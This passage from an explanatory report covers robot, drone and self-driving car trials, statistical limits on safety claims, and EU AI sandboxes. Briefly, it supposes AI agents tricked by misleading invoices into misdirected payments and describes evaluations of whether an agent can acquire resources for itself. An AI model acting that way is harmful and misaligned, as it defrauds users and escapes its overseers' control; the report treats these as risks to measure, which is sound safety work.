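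The robots served 24 families and 10 businesses between 15 June and 7 August. Weng and colleagues report 402 services, 454 hours and 120.6 kilometres, while another count is slightly lower, at 382 services and 114.6 kilometres. Both distances are short, about what riders in Tsukuba covered in five average trial days.

Italy's highway code did not provide for driverless vehicles, so the organisers worked out temporary arrangements with the local police. They marked a lane for the robots, put up new road signs and warned passers-by about the robots' cameras. Even with the lane, the robots shared the streets with pedestrians, bicycles and cars. Congestion became one of the main problems because the streets were too narrow for both cars and robots. That finding is useful for a town planning such a service, though measuring the streets might have revealed the problem sooner.

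Insurance was another difficulty. The university behind the project, the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, already had a policy for its research, and the insurer charged 850 euros more to cover liability for the robots in the town. One project member took the policy to mean that the insurer considered the robots safe on the street.

The premium was weaker evidence than that, because the insurer did not base the extra charge on precise data about the robots' risks, as *On Robots and Insurance* (Morachioli, Trieste and colleagues, 2016) explains. Insurers normally calculate a premium from how often accidents happen and how much harm they do. Morachioli, Trieste and colleagues consider such a contract potentially hazardous for both sides, tolerable for an exceptional test but unsuitable for a robot on general sale. Some of them work at the institute that bought the policy, so they had no obvious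 reason to play down its value.

The researchers chose to measure the robots' technical performance and ease of use, whether residents accepted them, and whether the service was affordable. They published their findings. They reported no accidents but acknowledged that the trial was too short and too controlled to reveal problems such as vandalism. The users had volunteered, so their approval is a poor guide to what drivers stuck behind a robot thought.

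### Did Italian law change?

The Peccioli trial does not seem to have changed any national law. The arrangements with the police applied only to the trial, and the legal status of a driverless robot was still unsettled afterwards.

In July 2022 the Italian government authorised the company Yape to test delivery robots in Milan. *Innovazione* (Dipartimento per la trasformazione digitale, 2022), a government press release, describes a two-wheeled robot that carries up to 10 kilograms, with its speed capped at 6 km/h for the trial. Yape would spend six months mapping routes and testing how the robots detect obstacles, then six months delivering goods to residents of one district. The company needed a temporary exemption for the trial, just as the Peccioli team had needed special arrangements in 2010.

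The exemption came through Sperimentazione Italia, a regulatory sandbox that a 2020 law opened to most kinds of innovation. Ranchordas and Vinci (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, explain the procedure:

1. The applicant identifies the rules that block the project and describes its benefits, its risks and how to reduce them.
2. Officials have 30 days to assess the request and another 30 to decide.
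3. The trial runs for up to a year, and officials may extend it once.
4. The applicant submits a final report, which the ministries assess.
5. If the assessment is favourable, the authorities may propose a permanent change to the rule.

This is a clear improvement on Peccioli, where a successful trial did not lead to any particular next step. But the ministries assess benefits for quality of life and the environment, and the procedure as Ranchordas and Vinci describe it does not specify which failures a company must record. Officials could therefore find that a robot benefits both without knowing how often it collides with people.

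When Ranchordas and Vinci wrote their article, public documents showed only two admitted projects: Yape's robots and self-driving buses on about 5 kilometres of road in Turin. The government had announced both but had not published the authorisations. They accept that companies have legitimate secrets, but worry that this secrecy discourages applicants and keeps other regulators from learning from the trials. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the trials respect constitutional rights.

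Their criticism is fair. The government could address much of it by publishing which rule it has relaxed, where, and on what conditions, without revealing any company's designs. People who walk through the trial area have a stronger claim to that information than to the robot's software.

Italy may still adopt a permanent rule. *Il nuovo Codice della Strada* (2026), an outline of a new highway code from the transport ministry (Ministero delle Infrastrutture e dei Trasporti), promises clearer rules for small electric vehicles and easier use of pavements for people with powered mobility aids. Sixteen years after Peccioli, it mentions neither delivery robots nor driverless vehicles, but the ministry intends to leave technical details to secondary rules, which could cover robots.

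### American drone test sites

The United States planned much more explicitly to learn from its drone test sites. In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to establish six sites where companies and public bodies could test drones, as part of a programme to let drones share the sky with other aircraft. The FAA chose six public bodies to run them in 2013, including universities and state agencies, and added a seventh in 2016.

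The word "site" is slightly misleading, because by 2020 the FAA allowed these bodies to run tests almost anywhere in the country in uncontrolled airspace, generally up to 1,200 feet and away from airports. The tests were therefore limited partly by the type of airspace and partly by who supervised them, since a drone company that wanted to use this permission had to work with one of the seven organisations the FAA trusted to supervise the flights.

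The sites had to log each flight made under their special authorisation in an FAA database. They recorded how long it lasted, whether it involved a complex operation such as flying out of the operator's sight, and any accident. By the end of 2018 the database held records of about 15,000 flights. The sites also sent the FAA quarterly and annual reports.

*Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA had used test-site data directly in only "a few cases". One was a noise standard for drones, for which the data came from a separate research project at a site, not from the flight database. The FAA was also planning to use the database in deciding on an application for drone deliveries.

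In a 2016 document, the FAA said it planned to analyse the data by September of that year and share the results. When the auditors visited, it still had no plan for the analysis. GAO suggested starting with a fairly simple comparison of accidents and lost radio links against the time of day and the model of drone, to see whether some conditions or machines were riskier. Staff at three sites said they were collecting other useful data that the FAA had never requested.

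FAA officials gave their legal duties as the reason. The 2012 law told them to open the sites, set requirements for flights, and send Congress a final report when the programme ended, and they concentrated on these tasks. The final report was originally due in 2017, but by 2020 two extensions had moved the date to the end of 2023. Congress renewed the programme again in 2024, until September 2028. A duty to report only at the end is weak when a programme is repeatedly extended, and annual findings would have suited this one better.

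The sites did influence the FAA in less formal ways. Officials met their staff every month by telephone and twice a year in person, and learned what companies wanted to test and what stopped them. They also saw that the sites stayed acceptably safe under broader permissions, which gave them the confidence to grant other drone operators more flexibility. This is a real regulatory result, but the officials relied on their own observations of safety, which an outsider would find hard to check without an accident rate.

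Outsiders could see little of the research either. Thirteen of the 18 site users GAO interviewed said public information was limited. The FAA worried about exposing commercial secrets and seeming to advertise particular sites. GAO thought the FAA could explain how the research related to its plans without doing either.

The FAA partly agreed with the recommendation to plan its analysis and fully agreed with the one to publish more. It issued a data analysis plan in September 2020 and improved its website, and GAO closed both recommendations as implemented that year. The auditors wrote that the FAA "should now be better poised" to use the data. This confirms that a plan existed, but not whether any rule later drew on the analysis.

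The FAA's rules do not show whether the test sites influenced them. The FAA issued its main rule for small drones in June 2016, two years after the sites opened, but GAO does not list it among its examples of direct use. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight. All seven sites had hosted such flights by 2020, so some influence on the proposal is plausible but unproven.

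Drone operators also had a problem similar to one Tsukuba's officials had faced. A later GAO report argued that the FAA should explain more clearly how applicants can satisfy its requirements, to help them supply the information it needs.

### Light permission in Arizona

Arizona set hardly any conditions on self-driving cars. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support testing on public roads. A company that kept a human operator in the car needed no special test permit and did not have to file regular performance reports. In December 2016 Uber moved test cars from San Francisco to Arizona after California cancelled their registrations because the company had refused to apply for a permit.

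On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also disabled the car maker's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

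The operator was supposed to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The investigators considered her distraction the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for doing too little to keep its operators attentive, and listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had earlier reduced the crew in each car from two people to one.

The crash shows the risk of relying on attendants in any trial. People who watch a machine that nearly always works find it hard to stay alert, especially as the machine improves. Unlike Tsukuba's attendants, the operator at Tempe had a brake pedal and several seconds to use it, but she was not watching the road.

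Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. The investigators later recommended that Arizona require each developer to submit an application with a plan for handling inattentive operators. This requirement would have been a light burden, and engineers already understood the hazard from aviation. An application could not have corrected Uber's software, but an official who read one might have asked what would happen if the only person in the car stopped paying attention.

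### What California asked companies to report

Starting in September 2014, California required companies to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles to test self-driving cars. A company had to train its test drivers and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. It also had to report within 10 days any collision that caused injury or damage, and submit a yearly count of disengagements. The department publishes these reports, so competitors, journalists and residents can read them.

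A disengagement happens when the self-driving system hands over control because of a fault or the test driver has to take over for safety. The count looks like a measure of quality, and newspapers used it to rank companies. For 2018, Waymo reported about one disengagement every 11,000 miles and Apple about one every mile.

Apple's cars were probably worse than Waymo's, but not 11,000 times worse. For part of the year, Apple counted nearly every time a person took over, while other companies left out takeovers they judged unnecessary for safety. Companies often judge this afterwards by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had waited. Engineers at different companies may do this honestly and still reach different answers.

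Companies also test on different roads. One that tests on empty suburban streets will have fewer disengagements than one that tests in central San Francisco, even if its software is worse. A company can also lower its count by telling drivers to wait longer before they take over, which makes the test more dangerous. The count therefore penalises cautious companies, which is a serious fault in a safety measure.

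The reports are more useful for following one company over time, provided it keeps the same definition and drives on similar roads. Their descriptions of what went wrong may also be more informative than the totals. But the yearly count covers only test driving, so it excludes miles driven in a permitted commercial service. Some companies publish their own figures, as Waymo does with its mileage and crashes.

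### What Cruise left out

A crash on 2 October 2023 exposed another weakness in California's rules. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, as it was programmed to do, and dragged her about 20 feet.

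The first impact was hard to avoid, but the dragging that followed was the result of a design fault, and it was the most important thing for a regulator to know. The department said that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. Lawyers hired by the company later found that its staff had tried to play the full recording in meetings with regulators but had internet problems, and had not mentioned the dragging.

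On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing the risk to the public and the withheld information. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety regulator. It later admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The case shows how much a regulator depends on a company that holds the only full recording. Cruise had a duty to report, but this did not ensure that officials received the facts that mattered. They would have been better informed if the rules had required Cruise to hand over the complete video and sensor record automatically after any injury. A permit that the state can suspend is still valuable, because it let California respond quickly without having to prove a crime.

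Later rules filled some of the gaps. The federal order on crash reports, as amended in June 2025, gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes of self-driving cars and required monthly reports on many lesser ones. In April 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement count with reports on specific events, including certain system failures, hard braking and cars getting stuck in traffic. These events are easier to define than a "necessary" takeover, and they can happen in a car with no test driver. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, which gives the department information from a source other than the company.

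### South Korea's expiry dates

South Korea's regulation-free zones resemble Japan's special zones, but each exemption has an expiry date. The scheme began in April 2019 and is open only to regions outside the capital area, because the government also wanted to spread new industries across the country. In July 2019 the government approved the first seven zones, with a total of 58 exemptions. The zones covered fields including self-driving buses in Sejong, remote health care in Gangwon and blockchain services in Busan.

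A trial exemption lasts up to two years, and the government can extend it. If the trial goes well but the law has not yet changed, a company may be able to continue under a temporary permit. Otherwise the exemption lapses and the activity becomes illegal again.

The expiry date has an advantage over Tsukuba's open-ended trials because it stops a ministry from postponing its decision indefinitely. But it can also end a useful trial because officials were slow. The figure of 58 exemptions counts permissions and doesn't show how many reforms followed. Judging the scheme would require finding out how each exemption ended, and separating those that lapsed because the product was unsafe from those that lapsed because the company lost interest or the ministry did not act.

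South Korea's clearest legal change for street robots began with trials outside these zones. In December 2019 the robot maker Robotis obtained a company-level exemption to test a delivery robot in Seoul, where the regional scheme does not apply. At first a person had to accompany the robot. In 2023 South Korea changed the law so that robots with a safety certificate could use pavements nationwide. Japan's law on delivery robots also followed trials that had not needed a special zone.

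| Trial | What formed the boundary | What organisers had to report | Who could read it | What rule followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peccioli, 2010 | Marked lane, two months, two robots | The researchers chose what to measure | Anyone, through published articles | No national rule |
| US drone test sites, from 2014 | Approved organisations and a type of airspace | Flights, accidents, quarterly and annual reports | Mainly the FAA | A noise standard drew on site research; broader permissions for other operators |
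| Arizona before March 2018 | State borders | No regular performance reports | Nobody outside the companies | Suspension of Uber's tests after a death |
| California, from 2014 | A permit for each company | Collisions and yearly disengagements | Anyone | Driverless permits in 2018; proposed new reports in 2025 |
| South Korean zones, from 2019 | A region, an exemption and an expiry date | Trial results | Mainly the ministries | Depends on the exemption; the 2023 robot law had other roots |

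## How much can a trial without accidents prove?

A trial without accidents can rule out a high accident rate, but not a lower one that would still be unacceptable in a large service. For instance, Tsukuba's 30,000 accident-free kilometres are consistent with a rate of one accident every 10,000 kilometres. The calculation behind this figure works for both robots and AI agents, as long as the trial resembles later use and failures are independent.

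### The rule of three

Suppose every kilometre carries the same probability of an accident, p. The chance of getting through one kilometre safely is 1 − p, so the chance of n safe kilometres in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and

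p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, the trial would have had less than a 5% chance of ending without an accident. The result is therefore an upper limit with 95% confidence, not an estimate of the rate, which may be far lower.

Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and can make a side effect look more common than it is. A small trial gives a high limit even for a harmless drug.

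### From 115 kilometres to 275 million miles

Here is what the rule gives for two of the robot trials, for an invented AI trial and for self-driving cars:

| Record without a failure | Exposure | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| DustCart in Peccioli | 114.6 km | 2.6 accidents per 100 km |
| Tsukuba, to September 2014 | 12,793 km | 2.3 accidents per 10,000 km |
| Tsukuba, to August 2025 | About 30,000 km | 1 accident per 10,000 km |
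| An AI agent (invented example) | 10,000 tasks | 3 serious errors per 10,000 tasks |
| Self-driving cars without a death | 275 million miles | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles |

The Peccioli trial was too short to show much about safety. The robots reportedly travelled 114.6 kilometres without an accident, but a robot that had an accident every 38 kilometres on average would still have had about a 5% chance of doing the same. The distance was probably calculated rather than measured, since the test route was about 300 metres long and 382 services of 300 metres each come to exactly 114.6 kilometres. The robots therefore covered the same few streets again and again, so the trial provides little evidence about other streets.

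Tsukuba's limit is much lower, but it still matters for a sharing service. If 100 vehicles each covered 20 kilometres a day, they would reach 10,000 kilometres in five days, so the trials could not rule out an accident about every five days.

The agent in the table could make up to 300 serious errors a day if customers gave it a million tasks daily. To lower that limit to one a day, the developer would need three million tasks without a serious error. A company can run that many tasks much more easily than a city can organise Segway rides, though someone still has to check the results. More modest claims need fewer runs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control networks, calls for a few hundred clean runs in each test condition to show that the agent does damage less than 1% of the time.

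A single accident changes the calculation less than one might expect. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so one accident in Tsukuba would have raised the limit from 1 to about 1.6 accidents per 10,000 kilometres. Officials may have been right to suspend Eiheiji's driverless carts after one minor collision, but the reason would be what they learned about the carts, not the collision's effect on the statistics.

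Deaths are so rare that the rule requires very long distances. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied it to the American fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match that rate, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Matching the human rate for reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles without an injury.

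These are the most favourable cases because they assume no crashes, and self-driving cars will sometimes crash. To estimate a fatality rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, a company would need about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that cars 20% safer than human drivers really are safer, it would need about 11 billion miles. Even these distances are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. They conclude that companies can't establish safety by test driving alone.

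### What Waymo's mileage can show

The robotaxi company Waymo has almost reached the first of these distances. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. At the fatality rate Kalra and Paddock used, that distance would involve about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo accepts this and doesn't yet publish a separate fatality rate.

Waymo has plenty of data on injuries. At the human rate, its cars would have been in about 1,020 injury crashes, but they were in about 180, or 82% fewer. They would have been in about 58 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but were in about 3. Waymo's counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

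The human crash rate is harder to establish. Waymo uses police records and official mileage from the same areas, and gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

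The percentage reduction in each city depends heavily on the human crash rate there. Waymo's rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, where Waymo's reduction is largest, at 90%.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made their own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's result. The researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count, but the study isn't wholly independent, because they relied on Waymo for the mileage and Waymo quotes an IIHS official under the heading of research partners.

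The institute also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers. The whole study counted only 64 driverless crashes, so these results don't contradict Waymo's figures, which cover injuries and a longer period. But they show how unstable a result for one city can be. The institute couldn't calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they don't publish their mileage.

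Critics question how far the results apply. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. Waymo's injury comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of its five cities gets much snow. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list in December 2025, warns against comparing driving in easy conditions with an average that includes harder ones. It adds that a good average can hide risks shifted onto particular people.

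Waymo's use of local data largely addresses the complaint about easy conditions. Pedestrian injury crashes fell by 93%, so its cars do not seem to have shifted risk onto people on foot. The average reduction hides differences between types of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles fell by 96% at intersections but only 48% where one vehicle ran into the back of another. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on these streets is strong, but it does not justify assuming the same average reduction on a snowy motorway.

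### When the conditions change

An accident rate applies only to a particular machine in particular conditions. If riders had covered 300 of Tsukuba's 30,000 kilometres on narrow streets, the limit for those streets would be one accident per 100 kilometres, a hundred times higher than the limit for the whole trial. If they had not ridden there, the formula would give no limit. The police therefore had good statistical grounds for considering narrow streets separately.

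The same applies to attendants. If they prevent nine out of ten collisions, a trial that shows at most one accident per 10,000 kilometres with attendants shows only that there would be at most ten without them. Correcting for this requires a count of interventions, which nobody produced at the Tsukuba hearings.

Higher speeds also need separate evidence. Volunteers may be more patient or better trained than later customers. People who agree to test an AI agent may likewise give it clearer instructions than the public would, and they have no reason to trick it into sending them money.

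Testers can correct for some of these differences. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) do this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* by giving more weight to failures on tasks that are rarer in testing than in use. If payments make up 1% of test tasks but 10% of customers' tasks, each failure on a payment counts ten times. This works only if the developer knows both proportions and has tested every kind of task that customers will bring. A developer can meet those conditions when it chooses the test tasks from a known mix, but probably not when it gives an agent to volunteers who may not resemble the public.

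A new software version raises a similar problem. Strictly, the count should restart at zero, because an update can introduce new faults. Under that rule, a company that tests each monthly version of an agent on 10,000 tasks can never show that the current version's error rate is below 3 in 10,000, even after years without an error. Restarting is too strict for a small change that engineers can show to be harmless, but when a developer replaces the model that makes the agent's decisions, the greater danger is testing too little.

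Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, which is reasonable for measuring the effect of its service so far. Before release, each new version has to pass a separate set of tests; Waymo doesn't approve it based on the combined miles.

### When failures share a cause

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent. Copies of an AI model break this assumption because they share the same weaknesses. If a misleading invoice tricks one copy into paying the wrong account, it will probably trick many others.

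Suppose the 10,000 test tasks consist of 100 types with 100 tasks each. If all the tasks of one type succeed or fail together, the developer has really made only 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000. Real tasks will usually fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of tests as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of tasks in each type and r is the correlation between their results. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 10,000 tasks to about 920. The limit is then about 3 in 1,000, or some 3,300 errors a day at a million daily tasks.

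The errors may also come all at once. An agent could work for months without trouble, then make thousands of mistakes in an hour after a popular website changes its payment page. Regulators should worry most about this kind of failure, but the average error rate would be a poor predictor of it.

AI developers' published results can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines claims of zero or nearly zero failures. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, each of which the model could attempt 30 times. Neither number can be used as n in the formula without further information. A "0%" reported without the number of runs is even less useful, because it may also have been rounded.

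A shared cause matters most when a dangerous outcome requires several steps. Some developers test whether an agent could complete a harmful task, such as acquiring resources for itself, by starting it at each stage and checking whether it gets further. In these tests, a clean record means the agent never succeeded.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that fails all ten tries at each step of a four-step task. They calculate, with 97.5% confidence, how many tries the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The answer is at least 169 if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. The test results are the same in both cases, so a developer also needs to know whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

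Forty failed tries at each of the four steps can support the higher number if the steps are independent. The agent's success rate at each step could still be about 9%, but it would then succeed at all four in a row only 6 times in 100,000. If one hidden factor decides all four steps, such as whether the model knows a certain security flaw, the chance of succeeding at all of them could still be about 9%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a two-step example of this problem. Their method requires that the agent never does better at any step in real use than it did in the test, whatever happened in earlier steps, and the test doesn't check this.

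Good measurements of how often safeguards fail together seem to be scarce. *Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment* (2026) gives only an illustrative figure, for a care robot with three safety layers. It assumes that any two layers fail together 2% of the time, partly because of a shared language model. That is 2.5 to 5 times the rate if the layers failed independently.

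### Failures that nobody counts

A trial can also appear clean because nobody noticed the failures. If observers notice only half of them, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and for how long. An agent's mistake in a company's accounts is easier to miss than a robot's collision on a pavement, and may come to light only at the next audit.

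The developer can also distort the result by choosing when to stop. If an agent fails once in 100 tasks and the developer restarts the count after every failure, the developer will get 300 clean runs in a row after about 1,900 tasks on average, and could then claim a failure rate below 1%. A restart is fair if the developer has fixed the fault, but the report should still include the earlier failures.

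Li and colleagues offer a way to keep checking the results without this problem. They estimate the chance that the next session will bring a new kind of failure. Their method resembles a series of bets that this chance is already below a chosen threshold. Each session without a new kind of failure adds to the winnings, and each new kind reduces them. The developer can stop as soon as the winnings are large enough, and the stated confidence still holds.

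A test of this method used records of AI coding agents, with 538 categories of failure. It took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Using an AI system to label most of the failures cut the number of labels that needed careful checking to about 900, but raised the number of sessions to about 8,900, because the method has to allow for the labeller's mistakes. The result covers only new kinds of failure, so a developer still has to fix or control the known ones.

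### Evidence other than accidents

Small trials can still be useful. Near misses, deliberate tests of hazards and engineering arguments can all add to the evidence from a small sample.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so organisers can measure their rate sooner. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 96 near misses would be enough to estimate the rate to within 20%. Near misses also reveal causes, as when a radio link was blocked in Kansai and nobody was hurt. But to work out an accident rate from them, organisers need to know how many near misses there are for each accident, and they can't learn that from a trial without accidents. The ratio may also change when the attendant leaves.

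Deliberate tests can repeat a situation many times even if it is rare on the street. The accident rate from a hazard is how often the hazard occurs multiplied by the chance that the machine fails to cope with it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the vehicle once every 1,000 kilometres, and the vehicle avoids a dummy pedestrian in 300 tests out of 300. Its failure rate is then at most 1%, so such accidents would happen at most once every 100,000 kilometres. This limit is ten times lower than the one from all of Tsukuba's riding, and engineers could run the tests in a few weeks.

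The street trial is still necessary in this example to measure how often pedestrians step out and at what distance, and to find hazards missing from the tests. Waymo used a similar approach for deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of crash that kill people today, but not about new kinds that only a self-driving car would cause.

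An engineering argument can show that some failures are impossible or that the damage they do is limited. If a vehicle's motor cannot drive it faster than 6 km/h on level ground, it cannot crash there at 10 km/h, and no number of test rides could show this as convincingly. The argument fails if one of its assumptions is wrong, for example if the path is not level.

Waymo combines these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to release, and then uses the crash record to check whether the argument was sound. A regulator could ask a developer running a small trial to do the same, provided people outside the company can examine the argument. Kalra and Paddock still expect some uncertainty to remain. They recommend rules that include, from the start, pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and a way to change the requirements.

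## What are AI sandboxes, and what have they produced so far?

AI sandboxes have so far produced guidance for developers and some case studies, but little published evidence of how often AI systems fail. They differ widely in how much they relax the law. Spain, the British medicines regulator and Singapore offer companies advice or testing and leave the law almost unchanged. Utah signs agreements that soften or suspend particular rules, and a bill in the US Senate would let companies seek exemptions from federal rules for up to ten years.

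In 2003 Waseda's engineers needed a zone because the police could not otherwise let their robot walk on the street. Companies can release most software, often including AI agents, without asking any authority. A sandbox therefore has to attract them with a benefit other than permission, such as legal certainty or protection from fines. This weakens the regulator's position, because a company that dislikes the reporting duties can stay out.

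### What the EU's AI Act provides

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires every member state to set up a national sandbox or join another country's. The procedure in the EU AI Act's Article 57, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, is for systems that are not yet on the market:

1. The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan. Under the European Commission's draft rules, it would cover objectives, timetable, methods and safeguards, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).
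2. The company develops and tests the system for a limited time, in real use if the plan allows it. The authority advises on risks and on what the law requires.
3. If a significant risk appears, the company must reduce it. If that proves impossible, the authority can suspend or end the trial, and must inform the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator.
4. The authority writes an exit report on the activities, the results and the lessons.

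The exit report helps the company because the bodies that later check the product must take it "positively into account". But it does not create a legal presumption that the product complies, which a company can get by following an official EU standard. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, expects the lack of this presumption to deter some companies, along with the need to show their algorithms to a regulator that may also be advising competitors. Large firms that can pay for legal advice and testing have the least reason to apply.

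Outsiders will see an exit report only if both the company and the authority agree to publish it. Even the Commission needs the company's consent to read one. This is a serious weakness, since a company has little reason to publish a report on its product's failures. But the authorities must also write annual reports covering incidents and lessons, and put at least a summary online. An authority could describe a failure there without naming the company or revealing its designs.

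A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox. But it is still liable for damage to third parties, as Fukuoka's robot makers were. Ahern suggests compulsory insurance, partly because the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability law in 2025.

The protection from fines removes a penalty, but the Act does not relax any rules for most participants. The main exception is Article 59, which lets developers reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves an important public interest, such as health or energy supply. The developer must also need the data, keep them secure, not share them outside the sandbox, and delete them afterwards, as Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) explains.

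### Consent to a real-world test

Articles 60 and 61 cover real-world tests outside a sandbox of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The company must submit a test plan to the authority and register the test. It may run the test for up to six months and extend it once for up to six more.

Participants must give informed consent in advance. The company has to tell them what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask for a decision to be reversed or disregarded. They can leave at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would defeat the test, but then the test must not harm the people involved.

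These are stronger protections than pedestrians had in Tsukuba, where nobody asked for their consent before riding a Segway past them. But the Act requires consent only from people who participate in the test. If an agent writes emails for a volunteer, the volunteer has consented, but the recipients probably have not. The duty to make decisions reversible is also easier to meet for a loan refusal than for an agent's payment to a fraudster, which the company may be unable to recover.

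In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended Article 60 to AI in more kinds of regulated product. A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in a further group of products, including vehicles and aircraft. Before allowing these tests, a state must write its own rules for them and notify the Commission.

### The new deadline and Spain's early start

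The same regulation moved the deadline for member states to open their sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Most countries were far from ready. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, reports Ahern's August 2025 count, which covers 26 of the 27 members: Spain had a running sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. When negotiators agreed on the delay in May 2026, still only one sandbox was operating, according to The Regulatory Review.

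The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, had already counted Denmark's sandbox as operational in May 2025. The disagreement is probably about definitions, because the Danish scheme began as help with data protection law. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has first tried a simulation, working through two medical AI cases and publishing the results in March 2026, according to its *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

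Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems in fields such as employment, biometrics and medical devices. Its rules required permanent confidentiality for participants' trade secrets and commercial plans. The sandbox relaxed few requirements, because most of the duties participants practised were not yet binding. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems now take effect in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

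In December 2025, the Spanish authority published guidelines, drawing on the pilot, that explain how to meet the Act's requirements on subjects such as risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. They are useful to companies that were not in the pilot, and they came two years before the main deadline. But they do not report how often the 12 systems went wrong, so they add more to legal knowledge than to safety knowledge.

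The pilot has not produced a formal standard either. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for AI Act standards in May 2023, long before Spain admitted any participants. The first, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in preparation, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Sandboxes could still test whether the drafts work in practice, but Ahern sees a danger that a sandbox authority will interpret the Act in a way that a later standard contradicts.

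A company may also look for the most lenient of up to 27 authorities. The EU AI Act's *Article 58* requires the Commission to set common rules to prevent this. On 4 December 2026, the member states also agreed on principles for all kinds of sandboxes, not only AI ones. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that these include a way to stop harmful trials and guidance on collecting and analysing results. The principles are only a recommendation, so their effect will depend on each government.

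### Britain's AI Airlock and AI Growth Lab

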